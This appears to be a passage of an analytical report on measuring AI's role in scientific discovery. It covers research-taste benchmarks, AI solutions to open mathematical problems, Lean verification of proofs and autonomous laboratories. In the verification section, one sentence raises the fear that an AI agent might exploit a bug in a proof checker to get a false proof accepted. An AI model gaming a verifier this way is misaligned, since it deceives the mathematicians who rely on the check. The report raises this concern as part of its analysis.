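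TASTE is a small test, however. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 preferences about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so even its lead over chance is uncertain. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A more basic problem is that the answer key consists of opinions about research nobody had carried out, so a model that correctly disagreed with the experts would lose marks. The result is good evidence that models do not share these researchers' judgement, but weaker evidence that the models' judgement is bad.

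On TasteVal, where experiments have real outcomes, AI does much better. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model a fixed research problem and let it propose experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same results, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. One weakness was that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, while the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that.

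Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component that did not already exist in the literature, and none of the human submissions did either. The tasks evidently reward combining known methods skillfully, so they can't show whether AI is worse than people at invention.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four areas of computer science. The AI proposals fell well short, mainly in turning a direction into a concrete approach rather than in finding the directions that people work on. Models may have done better on TasteVal because they could try an experiment, see what happened and adjust, while a proposal has to be sensible before any results exist. Matching the human community is a questionable standard, since an original idea would count against a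 model. However, blinded expert reviewers gave the standard some support by rating the proposals that no human paper shared as the weakest.

Chandra and colleagues explain that physics scores leave out much of the work of research because a computer can mark an answer only after physicists have constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

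| Step of research | Benchmark evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | TASTE | 60% agreement with experts (people: 77%) |
| Forming a hypothesis or approach | IdeaTaste | Well below human communities |
| Designing tests and interpreting results | TasteVal | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best experts |
| Calculating an answer | TheoPhysEval | 49 of 50 |
| Reproducing a finding | ReplicationBench, PHYRD | Not comparable with a human score |
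| Getting others to use a result | None | None |

Scores are highest on tasks whose answers are easiest to check. This may partly reflect training, since developers can also train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark. It certainly reflects how the tests were built. Chandra and colleagues excluded important open problems, because contributors would want to publish the solutions, and kept what they call "turn-the-crank" problems. If a researcher spends a fifth of the week on such calculations, handing them all to Astra would make the researcher's work only 1.25 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

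No benchmark covers the last step, because a test ends when someone marks the answer. METR's merge study came closest by replacing the automatic score with the judgment of the people whose approval the work would have needed.

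## Do solved open problems measure discovery better?

An unsolved problem has no known answer for a model to memorise and no answer key that could contain errors. It can still be a poor measure of discovery if a company picks it after solving it, because the company can make almost any result sound important. Using a list that experts published in advance prevents the company from picking problems this way. If the experts wrote the list before AI could solve anything on it, they judged the questions interesting without knowing which would suit a machine. People have usually tried to answer these questions for years, so the rate at which AI solves them can also be compared with the human rate.

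Lists that someone can still edit give weaker evidence. OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had produced that ranking, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026). In March 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem that had an AI-generated solution from the open-problem set in its *FrontierMath*, because it decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right. That judgement may have been correct, but such judgements are more convincing when experts make them before a solution exists.

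### The lists in 2026

In 2018 the mathematician Ben Green began circulating 100 open problems, many of them about patterns in whole numbers. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025. Three more results had appeared by August 2026. Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, settled Problem 44 with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's Astra answered half of Problem 100 by constructing a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite groups of permutations cannot approximate. Ma, Tang and Xu solved Problem 90, with no recorded credit to AI.

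In 1998, Stephen Smale listed 18 problems for the next century, and people had solved four of them before 2026. Levent Alpöge and Claude then found a counterexample to another problem on the list, the Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed as a whole if it can be reversed near every point. The list also includes the Riemann hypothesis and a version of the Navier–Stokes problem.

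Three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems now have solutions. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and AI solved the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem in the autumn of 2026. Williams reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. In late November, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem were still open.

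Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps the longest list, a collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 565 of the problems are solved and 652 are open. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to one of the best-known problems, a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

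| List | Problems | Solved without AI | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Smale's problems | 18 | 4 | 2, or 3 with Navier–Stokes |
| Green's problems | 100 | 14 since 2019 | 1 and a half |
| Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17 | none |
| Erdős problems | 1,217 | no reliable count | no reliable count |

The figures for Green's list and the Open Problems Project run only to August 2026, so they omit anything in OpenAI's October release. The rows also can't be added together, because the lists overlap. The Riemann hypothesis appears in two of them, Green's Problem 44 is also Erdős Problem 1202, and *Green's open problem list* (Rao, 2025) matches Green's Problem 81 with Erdős Problem 510.

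### How many solutions would be surprising?

Green's list has a steady enough history for a simple test. If solutions arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least *k* in one year is

P(*N* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*i* / *i*!

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1. Thirteen solutions in seven years make λ about 1.86.

| Solutions in a year | Chance of at least that many at the old rate |
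|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 6 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.3% |

Five solutions in a year would therefore be surprising, and six would be hard to attribute to chance. At the old rate, the chance of five or more in a year is 4%, or about 6% after allowing for the uncertainty of a rate based on 13 solutions. The three results from the first eight months of 2026 are not surprising. At the old rate, three or more would appear in eight months about 13% of the time, and one of these three results answers only half of a question.

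A threshold of five solutions a year would also often miss a real change. If the true rate doubled, only about 32% of years would reach it.

The lack of AI solutions to problems in the Open Problems Project also provides almost no evidence about whether AI could solve them. Only four of the problems were solved from 2011 to 2024. At that rate, there is about a 62% chance that none would be solved between January 2025 and August 2026.

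Even a short list of problems can show a very large change. One Millennium problem was solved in the first 25 years, and at that rate the chance of two being solved in a single year is about one in 1,300. Even if the true rate had been three times higher, the chance would be below 1%. Something clearly changed in 2026, but part of the change was in effort, because AI companies chose these problems and spent heavily on them. The solution rate for famous problems can therefore rise much faster than the rate for mathematics as a whole.

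### Old solutions, missing dates and missing failures

The record of the Erdős problems is much messier, even though a longer list should solve the statistical problem. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem, which led him to a published solution he hadn't known about. With Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working at OpenAI, Sawhney found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. An OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution.

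Finding a forgotten proof is a useful step of research that AI does well, but it adds no new theorem. The same mistake recurred on Christmas Day, when Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate working with Price, posted an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to examine 700 problems marked "open", and reported new solutions to four and existing solutions to nine. A count of problems whose status changed from open to solved would have included all 13, although only four of the solutions were new.

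Problem 333 also shows why the solutions are hard to date. The paper that solved it was published in 1977, but its status didn't change until 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. Dating each solution by the paper that Bloom cites, which Bloom warns against, shows a rise in solutions in 2024 that nobody has explained well. The website, which Bloom launched in 2023, may have drawn mathematicians to the problems.

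Announcements often leave out the failures as well. When OpenAI announced ten advances in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI disclosed more in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised figures on attempted problems and reported that a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. It described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. In May, a separate DeepMind team had solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%. The two sets of problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but either percentage is more informative than the number of successes alone.

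AI can also reduce how many problems people solve. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can. If others do the same, some AI solutions will replace ones that people would have found, and the total will rise by less than the number of problems AI solves.

Counting solved problems gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a minor puzzle. Erdős offered prizes for many of his problems, from $10 to several thousand dollars, depending on how hard or important he thought they were. Weighting solutions by these prizes would partly correct this, using judgements he made before anyone knew the answers, but many of his problems carry no prize.

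Counts also leave out partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, lie on one line. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, a Claude model raised the proportion proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros lies beyond a certain distance from the line, a result that Calegari said nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. The full proof appeared six weeks later. A count of solved problems would include only the last of these three results.

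### What a computer check settles

Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Experts can take years to check a long proof. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, but mathematicians and programmers confirmed it in about a day because it was written for the proof checker Lean.

Lean breaks a proof into tiny logical steps and passes them to a kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each one. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author, or to follow the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

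1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained one that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

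Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code passed verification and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found a series of bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and elsewhere. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, though Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked. In response, Breitner created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was finished just before Alpöge's proof arrived, and was among the programs that accepted the proof. There is no longer reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true.

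The third check is harder for most other problems. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues observed four days later that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A valid proof of a slightly different statement leaves the original problem open. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. The safest solutions to count are for problems that had a public formal statement before anyone solved them, like the 353 Erdős problems that DeepMind attempted.

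### Solutions without understanding

Lean's kernel accepts trivial theorems as readily as profound ones, and it can accept a profound theorem that no person understands. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

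The 25 Fields medallists who called problem-solving a proxy for understanding had raised this concern two months earlier. Tao and the other signatories wrote that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. They also thought that an AI's ideas would never come fully to life unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and connect them to existing work.

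The Riemann hypothesis shows how the proxy used to work. In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure solving it would take a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may well contain one of these, but nobody has yet extracted it. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says mathematicians used to judge by outcomes alone, which worked until there was a way to automate them.

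The best reply comes from Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, who agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he writes that some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and does not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. OpenAI has given Gowers early access to its models but has never paid him.

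In a reply in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it.

Gowers's reply shows that a solution can be worth having for its own sake, so a count of solved problems measures something many mathematicians want. It doesn't show that the count measures understanding, and Gowers doesn't claim that it does. He even gives an example that supports the other side. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but learned a good deal about sequences of differences by trying, an experience nobody gets from a machine's solution.

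Solutions also vary in how much understanding they bring. Gowers observes in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* that nearly all of the most celebrated AI results have been counterexamples. A counterexample can settle a question with a single object and explain very little. But OpenAI's counterexample to the 1946 Erdős conjecture used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians improved on it within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples, so the fame of the early ones may give a misleading picture of what AI can prove.

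### Who solved it?

Measuring automation also requires deciding which solutions to credit to AI, and mathematicians have no agreed rule for this. The paper on the 1946 conjecture lists its author as "OpenAI". The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a September 2025 workshop (Universiteit Leiden, 2026), reserves authorship for people. Alpöge says that he and Claude found the Riemann proof together. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

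The number of problems credited to AI in Epoch AI's open-problem set depends on the rule for assigning credit. Until September 2026, Epoch credited AI with a solution only if AI had clearly contributed the core ideas, and credited humans otherwise. On 11 August it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a highly symmetrical mathematical object, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones with special properties, which a team of three people and Claude had reported.

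In September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI had not solved alone. It relabelled several earlier solutions and recommended counting the new category as AI in any analysis that uses only two categories. A problem previously counted as solved by humans could therefore now count as solved by AI just because its label changed. A graph of AI's share over time would have to classify solutions by the same rule throughout.

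Epoch AI relies heavily on what the solvers say, who are not neutral. A company that sells a model gains from giving it the credit, while a mathematician whose career depends on original work may prefer to describe it as a tool. Disputes between people also make credit harder to assign. Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on the same Navier–Stokes problem as OpenAI, and mathematicians exchanged rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof before the company announced it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The number of solved problems does not depend on settling such disputes, so it is more reliable than any estimate of AI's share.

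Correctly crediting AI with a solution doesn't show how much time AI saved. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If the proof is correct, AI brought the solution forward by months at most.

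## What does the output of autonomous laboratories show?

Mathematicians could confirm a proof of 17 million lines in about a day because a computer can check every step. No program can do the same for a claim about a powder or a protein, because someone has to make the substance, measure it and interpret the measurement. An autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, automates much of this work. Its output could therefore be direct evidence of automation in the experimental sciences, provided that the laboratory has made what its owners think it has.

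### The closed loop

An autonomous laboratory works in a loop. A model proposes an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the model uses the result to propose the next experiment. People set the goal and the range of options beforehand.

Many laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as prevalent in materials science. A statistical model of the results so far predicts the result of every untried experiment, with a margin of uncertainty. Suppose the goal is to raise the yield of a reaction, and the best yield so far is 61%. The model predicts a yield of 60%, give or take 2 points, at one untried temperature and 55%, give or take 15 points, at another. One common rule picks the experiment with the highest expected improvement, which is the average gain over the current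 best, counting any worse result as a gain of zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.4 points at the first temperature and 3.5 at the second, so the robots try the second. The new result reduces the uncertainty around that temperature, and the calculation starts again.

### From Adam to GPT-5

Ross King, an organiser of the Nobel Turing Challenge, created the first robot scientist, Adam, in 2009, according to AIhub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). Adam worked out which genes in baker's yeast code for certain enzymes. The OECD calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Unlike the machines drug companies already had for testing long lists of chemicals, Adam formed hypotheses, planned individual experiments to test them and revised the hypotheses afterwards.

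King's second robot, Eve, looks for drugs. In 2018 it found that triclosan, a common antimicrobial, can target an enzyme that malaria parasites need while they lie dormant in the liver. Nature's *Inside the ‘self-driving’ lab revolution* (2026) reports that Eve screened about 1,600 chemicals, modelled how their structure related to their activity, and used the model to decide what to test. King admits that hiring a student would probably have been cheaper. His newest robot, Genesis, will cost about £1 million to build, but he expects it eventually to work for a tenth of the cost of human labour or less.

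Newer companies have more money and larger ambitions. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, is building autonomous laboratories for the physical sciences. Lila Sciences says its system developed an experimental cancer therapy at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that this claim comes from a company case study and hasn't been independently established. Published experiments are better evidence, and one of the most detailed comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds laboratory robots.

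### What GPT-5 did at Ginkgo

OpenAI and Ginkgo wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers break open bacteria and mix the contents, called lysate, with salts, sugars, other reagents and DNA that encodes the protein they want. The test protein glows green, so a sample's brightness shows how much protein the reaction has made.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, usually with 78 mixtures, each repeated in four wells. A program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots then dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

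In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set that record, called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) credits the saving to "an AI-driven autonomous lab", but people did more than load the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. When GPT-5's notes identified scatter between repeated samples as a problem, people reformulated the stock solutions. They also bought many of the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested. Halfway through, they changed the DNA design, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access,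 data-analysis tools and a preprint describing the record it was meant to beat. Performance then jumped, but because these changes were made at the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The older mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one cost about $1,283 ($422 per gram at 3.04 grams per litre). By a rough calculation from the published figures, cheaper reagents account for only about $64 of the difference. The remaining five-sixths came from using less lysate and DNA, and the laboratory's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 found reagents that gave a high yield with these smaller amounts, but better lysate and DNA probably helped too.

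The record-breaking measurements also came from reactions that people ran by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes that let in more oxygen than the robots' plates. Smith and colleagues compared these measurements with published results for the older mixture and did not report running that mixture alongside their own. When they used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly on a standard gel test. GPT-5 had optimised the mixtures for one protein, and they may need further work for others.

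### A-Lab's 41 new materials

The best-known dispute over an autonomous laboratory's output concerns A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

The researchers gave A-Lab 58 target compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each one, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If no recipe produced a powder that was more than half target compound, another program used data on which intermediate compounds had formed to propose starting powders that would avoid the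 unhelpful intermediates.

The results depended on the X-ray step. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. The resulting pattern of peaks can identify the crystal, but a mixture produces several overlapping patterns. A neural network estimated which crystals were present. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed mixture should produce and adjusts the proposal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The researchers had no measured patterns for the target materials, so they simulated those patterns from the predicted structures.

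Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly criticised the analysis. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as calling the refinement "completely novice human level". He joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in a full re-examination. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that none of the 43 products they examined was new, including two that A-Lab's team had obtained only after regrinding and reheating samples by hand.

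They counted 36 of the 43 as claimed full successes and the other seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36:

| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted atomic order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
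| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random. A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was supposed to contain three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom in a regular arrangement, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacked that peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggested an ordinary mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and it was 4.203 in A-Lab's powder. That is about a quarter of the way from the first value to the second, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel. Leeman and colleagues therefore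 think that A-Lab had made a well-known mixture. They identify five other products as probable relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

They mainly argue that anyone who claims a new material must show that known materials can't explain the data. A good fit to the predicted structure isn't enough, because different structures can give nearly identical patterns.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That is a reasonable aim for an engineering project, but it doesn't help to establish that the materials were new, because that doesn't depend on whether a person or a program did the refinement.

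In January 2026 the team published an *Author Correction*. It explains that by "novel" they had meant only that A-Lab's software had not encountered the materials before, and that these were "not necessarily new to science". The team also re-analysed the X-ray data by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The article now has a different title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and different results:

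| What was counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targets made | A-Lab's software and team, 2023 | 41 of 58 |
| Targets made | A-Lab's team by hand, with outside reviewers, 2026 | 36 of 57, and 4 unclear |
| Materials new to science | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 0 of 43 |

The total fell to 57 because one target had been in the software's training data by mistake. (The 36 targets in the corrected article are not the same set as the 36 successes that Leeman and colleagues analysed.)

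The correction describes the original claim of novelty as "subject to misinterpretation", which seems generous, since the 2023 article had "novel materials" in its title and stated that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. But the figures of 36 successes and zero new materials are compatible. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues ask whether that version was already known. A-Lab could therefore have made most of its targets, by the first standard, without discovering a new material.

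Anyone counting an autonomous laboratory's output therefore needs to specify what qualifies and who checked it. The total also depends on the unit counted. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that several of A-Lab's products were variants of the same compound. Counting each variant separately makes the output look larger than counting each structure once.

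Verification also made the indicator much slower. A-Lab ran for 17 days, but the original article was not corrected until nearly 26 months after it was published. In the meantime, anyone tracking discoveries would have had to choose between an early count of 41 and a critique that put the count at zero.

### Measures of autonomy

Researchers can also measure how well the laboratory works. *Degree of autonomy* is the share of decisions and physical steps that the laboratory completes without a person. *Throughput* is the number of experiments it runs in a given time. *Precision* is how closely the results of repeated runs agree. *Running time without intervention* is how long it works before someone has to step in.

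| Measure | A-Lab (2023) | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Work left to people | Choosing targets, loading powders, clearing faults, checking difficult X-ray fits | Writing robot instructions, preparing and loading reagents, improving the process, final tube tests |
| Throughput | About 21 recipes a day | About 200 mixtures a day |
| Precision | No comparable figure | Typical scatter of 17% between repeats |
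| Running time without intervention | Not reported | Not reported |

The throughput figures are not comparable, because baking a powder and filling a tiny well are very different jobs. A standard task would make comparison easier. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) examines one in which laboratories try to match a colour.

Measurement noise limits what high throughput can reveal. With a scatter of 17% and four repeats per mixture, each mixture's average has a standard error of 8.5%, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 12%. A real improvement of 10% could easily be missed. Testing thousands of mixtures doesn't solve the problem. The highest score will be partly due to luck, so Smith and colleagues were right to retest their best mixtures.

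A-Lab had human help during its "17 days of continuous operation". Staff could refill powders or clear a fault at one station while the others kept running. Szymanski and colleagues report an average fault rate of 3.9% over a year and a half. If that means 3.9% of experiments, and faults occur independently, only about 43% of days with 21 experiments would be free of faults. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams at night, a graduate student receives an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed. That is much less work than running the experiments, but a person still has to be available.

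### The acceleration factor

None of these measures shows whether the software chooses experiments well. The acceleration factor does. It is the number of experiments that a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number that the autonomous laboratory needs:

AF = *n*(reference) / *n*(laboratory)

Suppose the target is any mixture in the best 1% of possible mixtures. A reference method that picks mixtures at random has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of success within *n* experiments, which reaches 50% at *n* = 69. If the autonomous laboratory typically needs 12 experiments, its acceleration factor is 69/12, or about 6.

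If the target is instead the best 0.1%, random choice needs 693 experiments, so a laboratory that needs 20 would have an acceleration factor of about 35. The choice of target can therefore greatly change a laboratory's acceleration factor.

Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 published factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Some examples:

| Task | Reference method | Factor |
|---|---|---|
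| Metal films that conduct well and need little heating | Random choice | 100 |
| Bright quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) | Evenly spread samples | 37.5 |
| Tough 3D structures | Grid of designs | 18 or 56 |
| Electrolytes that conduct well | Random choice | 6 |
| Best temperature for a synthesis | Human experts | 1.3 |

The 3D structures have two factors because the researchers calculated one for each of two targets. The grid search tested 600 designs three times each, so a factor of 18 means the autonomous laboratory needed 100 tests where the grid needed 1,800. The advantage in quality was much smaller. When Adesiji and colleagues compared the best designs found after equal numbers of tests, it was at most 1.2 times.

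Random choice is a weak baseline, because chemists don't choose experiments at random. The synthesis task had only one setting to adjust, the temperature, and experts needed 13 or 14 trials where the software needed ten. In a harder test with ten variables, 50 expert chemists competed against an optimiser to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The software's advantage over people thus seems to depend on the number of variables, and its size can't be inferred from a factor measured against random choice.

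Only seven of the 33 factors come from physical experiments with both methods. The others come from simulations or from replaying old data. The median is 18 for the seven and 5 for the rest, but this is not good evidence that the method works better in real laboratories, because a team is unlikely to pay for a second set of experiments and then publish a disappointing comparison. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 studies of autonomous laboratories and found that only 40% tried to benchmark performance.

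Neither A-Lab's 2023 run nor the work at Ginkgo has a published acceleration factor, since neither included a reference campaign. A-Lab's results do give some idea of how much its learning loop contributed. Of its 36 confirmed successes, 30 came from the initial recipes based on published chemistry, and only six came from the stage in which the software learned from its failures. Most of the output would have been the same if the robots had worked through a fixed list of recipes.

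The factor also measures the number of experiments, not the time they take. A laboratory with a factor of 6 that runs each experiment ten times faster will reach its target 60 times faster than the reference method. Scientific American reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, a figure that probably combines both kinds of gain. Even a speedup this large has a limited effect on a whole project if choosing the target and verifying the product still take months (Amdahl's law).

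### More experiments and more knowledge

Autonomous laboratories have produced results mainly in chemistry, materials science and the parts of biology that work with small liquid samples. King told Nature that a robot arm can't catch a mouse in the corner of a cage, and some processes are still too expensive to automate. These laboratories still can't do most field research or clinical trials, so their output provides little evidence about automation in those areas. Even in chemistry, they work best when an instrument can quickly turn each result into a single number.

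Failures matter as much as successes when judging this indicator. A-Lab's team reported that only 30% of 353 recipes had produced their targets, and it investigated the 17 targets that A-Lab never made. Eleven involved reactions that were too slow, though people made two of these by regrinding the powders and heating them further. Three predictions were probably wrong because of errors in the underlying calculations. Smith and colleagues disclosed that two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs were fundamentally flawed, including one whose wells contained only glucose and ribose. Company announcements seldom include such figures, whether for autonomous laboratories or for solved problems.

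Failed experiments can also add knowledge that a count of new materials would miss. A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds, which let its software predict some outcomes without testing them. In some cases this ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes. An increase in experiments would therefore be a poor sign of progress, since the results of earlier experiments let the laboratory run fewer.

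Ginkgo tested 36,000 mixtures and found a cheaper way to make one protein, a fairly narrow result for so many experiments. The results also suggested some explanations, for instance that spermidine, a cheap additive, raises the yield by stabilising the cell's machinery. In one round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without it. But GPT-5 had not assigned spermidine at random, so the mixtures containing it probably differed in other ways too. Smith and colleagues say the explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

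The largest laboratories run far more tests. Recursion, a drug company, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week by photographing cells under different treatments. This capacity could help reduce the backlog of untested hypotheses that many scientists report, but only for hypotheses the equipment can test. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, argues that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited" but "intelligence-limited". His company sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

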